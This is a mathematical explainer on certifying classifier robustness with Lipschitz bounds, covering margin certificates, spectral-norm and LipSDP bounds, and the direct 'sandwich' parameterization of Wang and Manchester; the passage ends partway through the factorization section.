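# Sandwich layers for Lipschitz-bounded neural networks

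## What does a Lipschitz bound prove about a classifier?

A sandwich layer is a neural network layer whose output changes by no more than its input does, whatever values training gives to its parameters. Wang and Manchester (2023) introduced it in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* as a building block for networks with a guaranteed limit on their sensitivity. Ordinary networks don't come with such a guarantee. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the bias) and applies a simple scalar function (the activation) to every entry of the result. Small changes in the input can grow as they pass through the layers.

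That growth became a practical concern with image classifiers. In 2013 and 2014, two groups independently showed that a perturbation too small for a person to notice can change the class a network assigns to a picture. The second group, Szegedy and colleagues, named such inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that this group also computed upper bounds on how much each layer could amplify a perturbation and found them very large. Researchers proposed defences, but stronger attacks broke many of them. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) notes that many of the defences accepted at a single conference failed soon after acceptance. A Lipschitz bound instead gives a proof that covers every perturbation up to some size, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

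### From a bound to a certificate

A number $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound for a function $f$ when any two inputs $u$ and $v$ obey

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le \gamma\,\|u - v\|.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The smallest $\gamma$ for which this holds is the function's Lipschitz constant. Any larger $\gamma$ is also a valid bound, but less useful. For example, the function $3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3, so 3,000 is a valid bound.

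A classifier with ten classes computes ten scores and picks the class with the highest. The chosen class jumps abruptly at a decision boundary, so the Lipschitz condition has to apply to the vector of scores $F(x)$. Suppose $F$ has bound $\gamma$, class $y$ has the highest score at $x$, and $j$ is any other class. A perturbation $\delta$ of the input moves the score vector by at most $\gamma\|\delta\|$. The gap $F_y - F_j$ is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has $1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the gap can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\|\delta\|$. The worst case is a movement that lowers the top score and raises the rival's by equal amounts. Since the runner-up is the closest rival, the predicted class cannot change within the radius

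$$r(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this result, the margin certificate, in 2018. Once $\gamma$ is known it costs a single evaluation of the network.

If a network has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and its top two scores for an image differ by 0.5, the certified radius is $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.354$. Papers in this field usually report results at perturbation sizes of 36/255 (0.141), 72/255 (0.282) and 108/255 (0.424), with pixel values running from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. The certificate therefore covers the first two sizes but not the third, which would need a gap of about 0.6. With a bound of 2 and the same gap, the radius would fall to 0.177 and the certificate would cover only 36/255. In a 32 × 32 colour image, a perturbation of that size could shift one of the 3,072 values by 36 steps, or all of them by about two thirds of a step.

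The gap alone does not measure robustness. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the gap and the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the radius does not change. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A conventionally trained network with 56 layers has a gap of 10.2 on this image, but the gap falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz bound 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula corresponds to a gap of only about 0.34.

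The factor $\sqrt{2}$ can sometimes be improved. If the last layer is linear with rows $w_i$, and $L_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it, then $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_y - w_j\|$ can replace $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma$ for each rival class $j$. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

### Certified accuracy, accuracy under attack, and correctness

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If a network misclassifies an image with high confidence, the certified radius for that image is large. A function that returns the same scores for every input has an unlimited radius everywhere, yet it is right only a tenth of the time on ten equally frequent classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become the optimal solution to their training problem if the required radius is extremely large.

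Certified accuracy at size $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched for a harmful perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$. Because another attack might succeed where this one failed, empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

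Certified accuracy, a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, can be far below its accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers, with a loss function that rewards large certified radii. Under a strong attack of size 0.2, 86.90% of its test predictions remained correct, against 72.38% for a conventionally trained counterpart. However, the largest radius the method could guarantee for more than half of the test images was 0.029. We can't tell from these numbers how much of the gap is robustness that the proof misses and how much is weakness in the attack. For this reason, Wang and Manchester report certified and empirical accuracy in separate tables, and measure empirical accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks.

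The Lipschitz bound and the certified radius both use the Euclidean norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues reached a median certified radius of 1.02 on a small network, but if an attacker may change every pixel, this guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.036 per pixel. A rival method of the time certified changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for most inputs on the same architecture.

### Bounding a network layer by layer

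So far we have assumed that $\gamma$ is known. For a single linear layer $Wx + b$, it is easy to find. The bias cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. This factor is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, which equals the largest singular value of $W$. A square matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $Q^\top Q = I$. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1. A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. Because $v^\top(\gamma^2 I - W^\top W)v = \gamma^2\|v\|^2 - \|Wv\|^2$, the bound $\|W\| \le \gamma$ holds exactly when $\gamma^2 I - W^\top W \succeq 0$.

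The common activations are slope-restricted, meaning that the slope between any two points on the function's graph is between 0 and 1. The standard example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are also slope-restricted. Any such function has Lipschitz constant at most 1, so applying it to each entry of two vectors cannot increase the distance between them.

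Composing functions multiplies their Lipschitz bounds. A network with weight matrices $W_0, \dots, W_L$ and slope-restricted activations between them therefore satisfies the product bound

$$\gamma = \prod_{k=0}^{L} \|W_k\|.$$

The product of the layers' spectral norms takes little compute, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks. However, power iteration, the standard algorithm for spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues discuss this problem alongside rounding errors and flaws in certification software. They cite a demonstration in which a program certified 98.42% of a test set at a radius within which attacks found adversarial examples.

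### Why the product is usually too large

The product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant, as a network with one input and two ReLU neurons shows. Let $W_0 = \begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}$ and $W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\end{bmatrix}$, with no biases. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Each matrix has spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value, whose slopes are $-1$ and $1$, the output becomes $2|x|$ and the product bound is exact. The product bound has to hold for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1, including those with negative slopes. It is too large for ReLU here because its derivation doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slopes are never negative.

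In larger networks, the bound $\prod\|W_k\|$ loses tightness in the same way at every activation. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, start from the chain rule: near a given input, the network acts like the product $W_L D_L W_{L-1}\cdots D_1 W_0$, where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. The norm of this product reaches $\prod\|W_k\|$ only if each $D_k$ turns the direction that the previous matrix stretches most into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. With slopes between 0 and 1, the best alignment $D_k$ can achieve between two random directions tends to $1/\pi$ as the dimension grows. If one direction dominates in each weight matrix, the bound is too large by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer, or roughly 100 for five weight matrices. Scaman and Virmaux present this as the most their refinement could gain,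 since real weight matrices are neither random nor dominated by one direction.

Their measurements suggest that the bound is nonetheless very loose. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on a synthetic task with only two inputs, so a grid search could come very close to the true Lipschitz constant.

| Number of layers | Product bound | Grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 | 5 |
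| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248.2 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant changes little while the bound grows enormously. For AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the product bound was $3.62 \times 10^7$. Certifying a radius of 0.141 with that bound would require a gap of about 7.2 million between scores. The bound exceeds AlexNet's true constant by an unknown amount, because the network has too many inputs for a grid search.

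Because the product bound is loose, forcing it down to a chosen value also limits which functions the network can represent. Under a product bound of 1, a network with a single hidden ReLU layer can get no closer to the shape of $|x|$ than $|x|/2$, however many neurons it has, even though $|x|$ itself has Lipschitz constant 1.

### The exact constant is out of reach

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant, rather than a bound on it, is NP-hard for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. No algorithm can therefore do it in polynomial time for all such networks unless P = NP. The problem is hard because each hidden neuron is either on or off, and the constant is the maximum over patterns of on and off neurons. Their proof uses the two weight matrices to encode the known hard problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube.

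Later work ruled out most ways around this difficulty. If the input dimension is fixed, the number of patterns that can occur is polynomial in the number of neurons, but the exponent grows with the dimension. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, gave strong evidence that this dependence on the dimension cannot be avoided. Restricting the network to a simple form does not help either. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, studied plain sums of ReLU neurons, which are convex and so easy to minimise. The Lipschitz constant of such a sum is the length of the longest vector obtained by adding up a subset of the neurons' weight vectors, and finding it is still hard in both senses.

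Approximating the Lipschitz constant is easier only in some cases. For these convex sums, efficient methods exist in low dimension at any fixed accuracy, but their running time grows steeply as the required accuracy increases. With three or more layers, approximating the constant within any constant factor is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, had earlier shown that approximation is hard when changes are measured by the sum or the maximum of their entries' absolute values.

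These statements describe the worst network, but training can produce one with a much tighter bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a small network with a refined layer-by-layer product. The bound was about 40 times the estimated true constant after conventional training, and 1.42 times after training that took the bound into account. They based the estimate on the largest gradient they could find, which can't exceed the true constant, so the real ratios may be smaller.

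Training of this kind needs a bound that is close to the truth and that provably holds after every weight update. Existing methods each met only one of these requirements. Penalizing large spectral norms keeps the norms close to their target but doesn't hold them exactly there. Orthogonal layers hold every norm at exactly 1, but the product bound remains loose. A matrix inequality that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019 gives much tighter bounds because it exploits slope restriction, but the weights that satisfy it for a given bound form a non-convex set. Researchers who tried to keep training inside that set, by projecting the weights back or adding barrier terms to the loss, ran into a computational bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

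## What is the matrix inequality, and how tight is its bound?

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) states its condition on the weights as a linear matrix inequality (LMI). If the weights satisfy the LMI for some $\gamma$, then $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound for the network. Sandwich layers always produce weights that satisfy this condition, so any slack in the LMI carries over to sandwich networks.

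### One inequality for each neuron

Run a network on two inputs, and write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two runs. A neuron receives a number $v$ and outputs $z = \sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is a slope-restricted activation. Its output difference is $\Delta z = s\,\Delta v$ for some slope $s$ between 0 and 1, and therefore

$$\Delta z\,(\Delta v - \Delta z) = s(1-s)(\Delta v)^2 \ge 0.$$

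Control theorists call this an incremental quadratic constraint. It is stronger than $|\Delta z| \le |\Delta v|$, the only property the product bound uses, because it rules out negative slopes. At slope $-1$, for example, the left-hand side would be $-2(\Delta v)^2$.

Each neuron gives one such inequality. We can multiply the inequality for neuron $i$ by any positive number $\lambda_i$ and add up the results. If $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $\lambda_i$, and $\Delta v$ and $\Delta z$ now stand for the vectors of all neurons' differences, the sum is

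$$\Delta z^\top \Lambda\,(\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0.$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ is the multiplier. Since the inequality holds for all positive $\lambda_i$, we can choose the values that give the smallest bound.

### From the neurons to the whole network

Take a network with one hidden layer, $y = W_1\sigma(W_0x + b_0) + b_1$. The biases cancel, which leaves $\Delta v = W_0\Delta x$ and $\Delta y = W_1\Delta z$. We want to prove $\|\Delta y\| \le \gamma\|\Delta x\|$, or equivalently $\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2 - \frac1\gamma\|\Delta y\|^2 \ge 0$. It is enough to find a $\Lambda$ such that

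$$\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\|\Delta y\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\,\Delta z^\top\Lambda(\Delta v - \Delta z)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, because the right-hand side is non-negative for every pair that the network can actually produce. Substituting for $\Delta v$ and $\Delta y$ turns this into a statement about one matrix:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma I & -W_0^\top\Lambda\\ -\Lambda W_0 & 2\Lambda - \frac1\gamma W_1^\top W_1\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

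We can simplify the inequality with a Schur complement. Suppose a symmetric matrix has diagonal blocks $P$ and $R$, lower-left block $Q$ and upper-right block $Q^\top$, and $P$ is positive definite. For a fixed $w$, the quadratic form $u^\top P u + 2w^\top Q u + w^\top R w$ is smallest at $u = -P^{-1}Q^\top w$, where it equals $w^\top(R - QP^{-1}Q^\top)w$. The whole matrix is therefore positive semidefinite exactly when $R - QP^{-1}Q^\top$, the Schur complement of $P$, is positive semidefinite.

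Taking the Schur complement of the block $\gamma I$ removes $\Delta x$ and leaves a test with one row per hidden neuron:

$$2\Lambda - \tfrac1\gamma\Lambda W_0W_0^\top\Lambda - \tfrac1\gamma W_1^\top W_1 \succeq 0.$$

We can also use the Schur complement in the opposite direction. The term $-\frac1\gamma W_1^\top W_1$ is what remains after eliminating an extra block $\gamma I$ for the output, so adding that block back makes every entry linear in $W_1$. With $L$ hidden layers and a multiplier $\Lambda_k$ for the neurons that $W_k$ feeds, the result is the matrix that Wang and Manchester start from:

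$$H=\begin{bmatrix}
\gamma I & -W_0^\top\Lambda_0 & & & \\
-\Lambda_0W_0 & 2\Lambda_0 & -W_1^\top\Lambda_1 & & \\
 & \ddots & \ddots & \ddots & \\
 & & -\Lambda_{L-1}W_{L-1} & 2\Lambda_{L-1} & -W_L^\top\\
 & & & -W_L & \gamma I
\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0.$$

The empty positions are zero because each layer receives input only from the layer before it. Matrices of this shape are called block-tridiagonal. To check that $H \succeq 0$ implies the bound for any depth, multiply $H$ from both sides by the stacked vector $(\Delta x, \Delta z_1, \dots, \Delta z_L, \Delta y/\gamma)$. With $z_0 = x$, the result is

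$$\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2 - \tfrac1\gamma\|\Delta y\|^2 - 2\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\Delta z_{k+1}^\top\Lambda_k(W_k\Delta z_k - \Delta z_{k+1}) \ge 0.$$

Every term in the sum is non-negative, so $\|\Delta y\| \le \gamma\|\Delta x\|$.

Fazlyab and colleagues write the same condition with all the signs reversed and $\rho = \gamma^2$ as the unknown, and they allow slopes in any interval from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) extends the condition to networks whose hidden units all depend on one another, so that computing the output means solving an equation.

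The LMI never gives a larger bound than the product of spectral norms. For one hidden layer, set $\gamma = \|W_0\|\|W_1\|$ and $\Lambda = \lambda I$ with $\lambda = \|W_1\|/\|W_0\|$. The two terms subtracted from $2\lambda I$ in the test then have eigenvalues of at most $\lambda$ each, so the result is positive semidefinite. The same argument works for deeper networks with one number $\lambda_k$ per layer, where $\lambda_0 = \gamma/\|W_0\|^2$ and $\lambda_k = \lambda_{k-1}/\|W_k\|^2$. Optimizing the multiplier can only lower this bound.

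### Why the LMI is easy to check but hard to train with

If the weights are fixed, every entry of $H$ is linear in $\gamma$ and $\Lambda$. The average of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, so the average of two valid pairs $(\gamma, \Lambda)$ is also valid. The valid pairs form a convex set, and finding the smallest $\gamma$ among them is a semidefinite program. Fazlyab and colleagues named this method LipSDP. A solver can find the global minimum, but this takes too much computation for large networks.

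Training also changes the weights, so $H$ contains the products $\Lambda_kW_k$ of two unknowns, and the weights that pass the test may not form a convex set. For example, a network with a single hidden neuron, $y = w_1\sigma(w_0x)$, passes if $2\lambda - (\lambda^2w_0^2 + w_1^2)/\gamma \ge 0$. The best choice, $\lambda = \gamma/w_0^2$, reduces this condition to $|w_0w_1| \le \gamma$. For $\gamma = 1$, the weights $(w_0, w_1) = (2, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 2)$ both pass, but their average, $(1.25, 1.25)$, fails because its product is 1.56.

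The two passing networks need different multipliers, $\lambda = \tfrac14$ and $\lambda = 4$. For any fixed $\Lambda$ the permitted weights form a convex set, but the union of these sets over all $\Lambda$ is not convex. Wang and Manchester point out that treating $\hat W_k = \Lambda_kW_k$ as the unknown restores convexity. In the example, averaging $\hat w_0$, $\lambda$ and $w_1$ separately gives $w_0 \approx 0.59$ and $w_1 = 1.25$, whose product is 0.74. Training must still maintain $H \succeq 0$, which an ordinary gradient step can violate.

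### Three networks by hand

Three networks with one input and two ReLU neurons show how tight the bound is. All their weights are $1$ or $-1$ and they have no biases. In each case, swapping the two neurons leaves $W_0W_0^\top$ and $W_1^\top W_1$ unchanged. If the multiplier $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$ passes the test, so does $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_2, \lambda_1)$, and by convexity so does their average. We can therefore take $\Lambda = \lambda I$, and the test becomes

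$$2\lambda I - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{\gamma}W_0W_0^\top - \tfrac1\gamma W_1^\top W_1 \succeq 0.$$

The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are eigenvectors of this matrix in all three cases, so we only need to check that both eigenvalues are non-negative.

For $|x| = \sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$, the weights are $W_0 = (1,-1)^\top$ and $W_1 = (1, 1)$. The eigenvalue for $(1,1)$ is $2\lambda - 2/\gamma$, which is nonnegative when $\lambda \ge 1/\gamma$. The eigenvalue for $(1,-1)$ is $2\lambda - 2\lambda^2/\gamma$, which is nonnegative when $\lambda \le \gamma$. Some $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions exactly when $\gamma \ge 1$, so the LMI gives a bound of 1.

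The zero function can be written as $\sigma(x) - \sigma(x)$, with weights $W_0 = (1,1)^\top$ and $W_1 = (1,-1)$. This swaps the two eigenvalues but leaves the conditions unchanged, so the bound is again 1.

The network $x = \sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$ has weights $W_0 = (1,-1)^\top$ and $W_1 = (1,-1)$. The vector $(1,-1)$ is an eigenvector of both subtracted terms, so the full matrix has the corresponding eigenvalue $2\lambda - 2\lambda^2/\gamma - 2/\gamma$. This eigenvalue must be nonnegative, which requires $\gamma \ge \lambda + 1/\lambda$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, so the bound is 2.

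| Function | Network | True constant | LMI bound | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $0$ | $\sigma(x) - \sigma(x)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $x$ | $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The multiplier can also correct for the scale of each neuron. The network $\frac{1}{10}\sigma(10x) + \sigma(-x)$ also computes $|x|$, but its product bound is 10.1. With $\Lambda = \lambda I$ the LMI bound is 5.05, and with $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$ it is 1. A separate $\lambda_i$ for each neuron can therefore give much better bounds than a single number per layer. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed the single-number variant, which takes less computation.

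### The LMI lets every slope vary independently

Let $a_i$ be the product of the two weights on the path through neuron $i$, and let $s_i$ be that neuron's slope. When the input changes by $\Delta x$, the output changes by $(s_1a_1 + s_2a_2)\Delta x$. The proof of the LMI uses only the fact that each slope lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds in the table have to cover every combination of $s_1$ and $s_2$. For both the $|x|$ network and the zero network, the factor multiplying $\Delta x$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which can reach 1, and the LMI bound is the same. For the network that computes $x$, the factor is $s_1 + s_2$, which can reach 2.

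Not all of these combinations occur. The two neurons of the zero network receive the same input, so their slopes are always equal and cancel. In the network that computes $x$, one neuron is on exactly when the other is off, so the slopes never add up to 2. The $|x|$ network reaches the combination $(1, 0)$ whenever $x$ is positive, so its bound is exact.

The combinations of on and off neurons that occur depend on the biases, which do not appear in the LMI. Adding biases to the zero network can give $\sigma(x+1) - \sigma(x)$, which has slope 1 between $-1$ and 0. Adding them to the network for $x$ can give $\sigma(x+1) - \sigma(1-x)$, which equals $2x$ between $-1$ and 1. The LMI bounds of 1 and 2 are exact for these networks. In any ReLU network, biases can switch each neuron on or off at the input $x = 0$, so every pattern of on and off neurons occurs for some choice of biases. A bound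 that depends only on the weights therefore cannot be smaller than the maximum slope over all patterns.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call this maximum the formal global Lipschitz constant. We will call it the worst-case constant. It suits training because a guarantee that holds for all biases doesn't need rechecking when they change at each step.

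### The mistake about coupled multipliers

Fazlyab and colleagues tried to make the bound tighter by relating the neurons to one another. All the neurons apply the same function $\sigma$, so they proposed adding a further inequality for each pair of neurons $i$ and $j$:

$$(\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j)\big[(\Delta v_i - \Delta v_j) - (\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j)\big] \ge 0.$$

This lets $\Lambda$ have off-diagonal entries, so the number of free values grows from one per neuron to roughly the square of the number of neurons. They claimed that this version gives the tightest bound of the family.

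The pairwise inequality is false. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. If the first neuron's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and the second's rises from 0 to 1, then $\Delta v = (1.5, 1)$ and $\Delta z = (0, 1)$, and the left-hand side is $(-1)(0.5 + 1) = -1.5$. The paper's notation doubles the expression, which makes it $-3$. The paper prints $-2$, but any negative value disproves the inequality.

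They also showed that the error can produce a false certificate. Their network, with the hyperbolic tangent as its activation, is

$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5.$$

The network $f$ has weights $W_0 = (-1,-1)^\top$ and $W_1 = (-1, 1)$, and it stays within 0.0843 of the cosine for $x$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. If we use only the pairwise inequality, the multiplier is the matrix $T$ with 1 on the diagonal and $-1$ off it. Then $TW_0 = 0$, because both neurons receive the same input difference, and $W_1^\top W_1 = T$. In the 2019 form of the condition, the hidden block is $2T - W_1^\top W_1 = T$, which is positive semidefinite, and the terms linking it to the input vanish because $TW_0 = 0$. The condition therefore holds for every positive $\gamma$, however small, which would imply that $f$ is nearly constant, even though its slope at $x = -1$ is 0.93.

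Up to sign, these are the weights of the zero network in the table. Two neurons with equal input differences cancel if they start from the same point, but here the biases of $1$ and $-1$ put them on different parts of the curve. Revay and colleagues explain the failed proof in the same way. The neurons share the function $\sigma$, but the output difference $\sigma(v + \Delta v) - \sigma(v)$ depends on the starting value $v$ as well as on $\Delta v$, so two neurons with different starting values apply different functions to their differences. The idea came from work on the stability of control systems with repeated nonlinearities. With a diagonal multiplier, the LMI gives this network a bound of 1, which is valid and close to its steepest slope.

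Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem for diagonal multipliers, and that version is valid. Fazlyab and colleagues reported in 2019 that the coupled version gave values almost equal to a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but an invalid method can also do this, so the match doesn't show that the LMI is tight. Some later work, such as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), has dropped the coupled version and lists only the variants with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still states the semidefinite program with the 2019 set of multipliers.

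### How far the bound can be from the truth

The ratio between the LMI bound and a network's true Lipschitz constant has no upper limit. A network that computes the zero function can have a bound of 1, although its true constant is 0. The bound can also be loose for networks that aren't constant. For example, $\sigma(x) - 0.99\,\sigma(x)$ has a true constant of 0.01, but its LMI bound is at least 1 because the LMI allows the two $\sigma$ terms to have different slopes.

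Wang and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, the LMI bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times the worst-case constant, the maximum over all patterns of on and off neurons. They first write the worst-case constant as the length of the longest vector formed by adding a subset of the neurons' weight vectors. They then replace each on/off choice with a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, which makes the squared length a quadratic expression in the signs. Next, they let each sign become a unit vector in a space of any dimension, and each product of two signs become an inner product. This gives a semidefinite program whose maximum is at least as large as the original, since ordinary signs are still allowed. By the little Grothendieck inequality, it is larger by at most a factor of $\pi/2$, and taking the square root gives $\sqrt{\pi/2}$.

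Wang and colleagues showed that LipSDP is the dual of this program. The dual of a maximisation problem is a minimisation problem whose optimal value is at least as high, and here the two values are equal. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, the two programs gave the same values.

A network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons shows a gap of this kind. Let the rows of $W_0$ be three unit vectors at angles of 120° to one another, and let all the output weights be 1. Any one of these vectors has length 1, the sum of any two also has length 1, and the sum of all three is zero. The true constant and the worst-case constant are therefore both 1. By symmetry we can again take $\Lambda = \lambda I$. The matrix $W_0W_0^\top$ has eigenvalue 0 on $(1,1,1)$ and $\tfrac32$ on every vector perpendicular to it, while $W_1^\top W_1$ has eigenvalue 3 on $(1,1,1)$ and 0 on the perpendicular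 vectors. The test requires $\lambda \ge 3/(2\gamma)$ and $\lambda \le 4\gamma/3$, which gives

$$\gamma = \frac{3}{2\sqrt2} \approx 1.06.$$

The bound is 6% too large, and the product bound is 2.12. The three unit vectors that maximise the relaxed problem are 120° apart, and no choice of signs can reproduce that arrangement.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Briët, Regev and Saket that it is NP-hard to approximate the underlying matrix norm within a factor smaller than $\sqrt{\pi/2}$. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with polynomial-time guarantees, and the hardness result supports this for one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues only conjecture that LipSDP is hard to improve, and they don't prove an approximation factor.

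They did measure a deeper network, using a related program for perturbations that may change every input value by up to a fixed amount. That program uses the same inequality for each neuron but measures the input in a different norm, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the Euclidean LMI. They trained ReLU networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and bounded the sensitivity of the score for the digit 8. They compared these bounds with the largest gradient at 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on the true constant.

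| Network | Product bound | Semidefinite program | Largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 neurons | 578.54 | 185.18 | 175.24 |
| One hidden layer, 256 neurons | 2,697.38 | 425.04 | 306.98 |
| 8 layers, 64 neurons per hidden layer | $8.237 \times 10^7$ | 8,327.2 | 1,130.6 |

For the 16-neuron network, Wang and colleagues also tried every pattern of on and off neurons and found a worst-case constant of 175.24, the same as the largest sampled gradient. Letting the slopes vary independently therefore did not loosen the bound, and the relaxation added about 6%. For the 8-layer network, the semidefinite program gave a bound about 7 times the sampled value, while the product bound was roughly 73,000 times that value. We can't tell how much of the factor of 7 comes from slack in the program and how much from a steep region that the random inputs missed.

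Xu and Sivaranjani reduce the slack by bounding the Lipschitz constant only over inputs within a given distance of one point, where they can compute a narrower range of slopes for each neuron. In the network $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x)$, for example, the slopes are fixed at 1 and 0 for all inputs between 1 and 3, so the bound falls from 2 to the true value of 1. In their experiments, the bound approached the exact local sensitivity as the region shrank. Certifying a test set this way takes a separate calculation around each image, whereas a network that satisfies the LMI needs only one $\gamma$ for all of them.

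## How does the Cayley transform satisfy the inequality for every choice of parameters?

Wang and Manchester construct a matrix $H$ that is positive semidefinite for any parameter values, then read the weights off its entries. This avoids having to choose the weights first and then test whether some multiplier makes $H$ positive semidefinite. Gradient descent can change the parameters in any way, and the resulting weights still satisfy the LMI.

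They call this a direct parameterization. They define a parameterization of a network as a differentiable map from a set of parameter vectors $\theta$ to the network's weights and biases. It is convex if that set is convex, and direct if the set is all of $\mathbb{R}^N$, so that any list of $N$ real numbers is valid. The substitution $\hat W_k = \Lambda_kW_k$ gives only a convex parameterization, whose set, unlike $\mathbb{R}^N$, has a boundary that a gradient step can cross.

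### Writing H as a product

For any matrix $P$, $PP^\top$ is positive semidefinite, because $v^\top PP^\top v = \|P^\top v\|^2 \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. If we write $H = PP^\top$ with a $P$ that depends on free parameters, the LMI holds for every choice of those parameters. Wang and Manchester relate this idea to a 2003 method by Burer and Monteiro for solving semidefinite programs. Revay, Wang and Manchester had already used it in 2020 for equilibrium networks.

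Feedforward networks are harder in one respect, because many entries of $H$ must be zero. In an equilibrium network, any hidden unit may feed any other, so almost every entry of $H$ may be nonzero. In a feedforward network, $H$ must be block-tridiagonal, and each hidden diagonal block must equal $2\Lambda_k$, a diagonal matrix with positive entries. A nonzero off-diagonal entry in one of these blocks would correspond to a connection between two neurons in the same layer. If we fill $P$ with arbitrary numbers, $PP^\top$ generally has nonzero entries in all the positions where $H$ must be zero.

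Choosing a block-bidiagonal $P$, which has nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and just below it, gives the tridiagonal pattern. For a network with two hidden layers ($L = 2$), it is

$$P = \begin{bmatrix}D_{-1} & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -V_0 & D_0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & -V_1 & D_1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & -V_2 & D_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

For a deeper network, the same pattern continues down to a last row with $-V_L$ and $D_L$.

Only neighbouring block rows of $P$ have nonzero blocks in the same column, so $PP^\top$ is block tridiagonal, with nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and next to it. Its diagonal blocks are $V_kV_k^\top + D_kD_k^\top$, and the blocks just below the diagonal are $-V_kD_{k-1}^\top$. A Cholesky factorization splits a positive semidefinite matrix into a lower-triangular matrix and its transpose. Applied block by block to a block tridiagonal matrix, it gives a factor with the same block shape as $P$.

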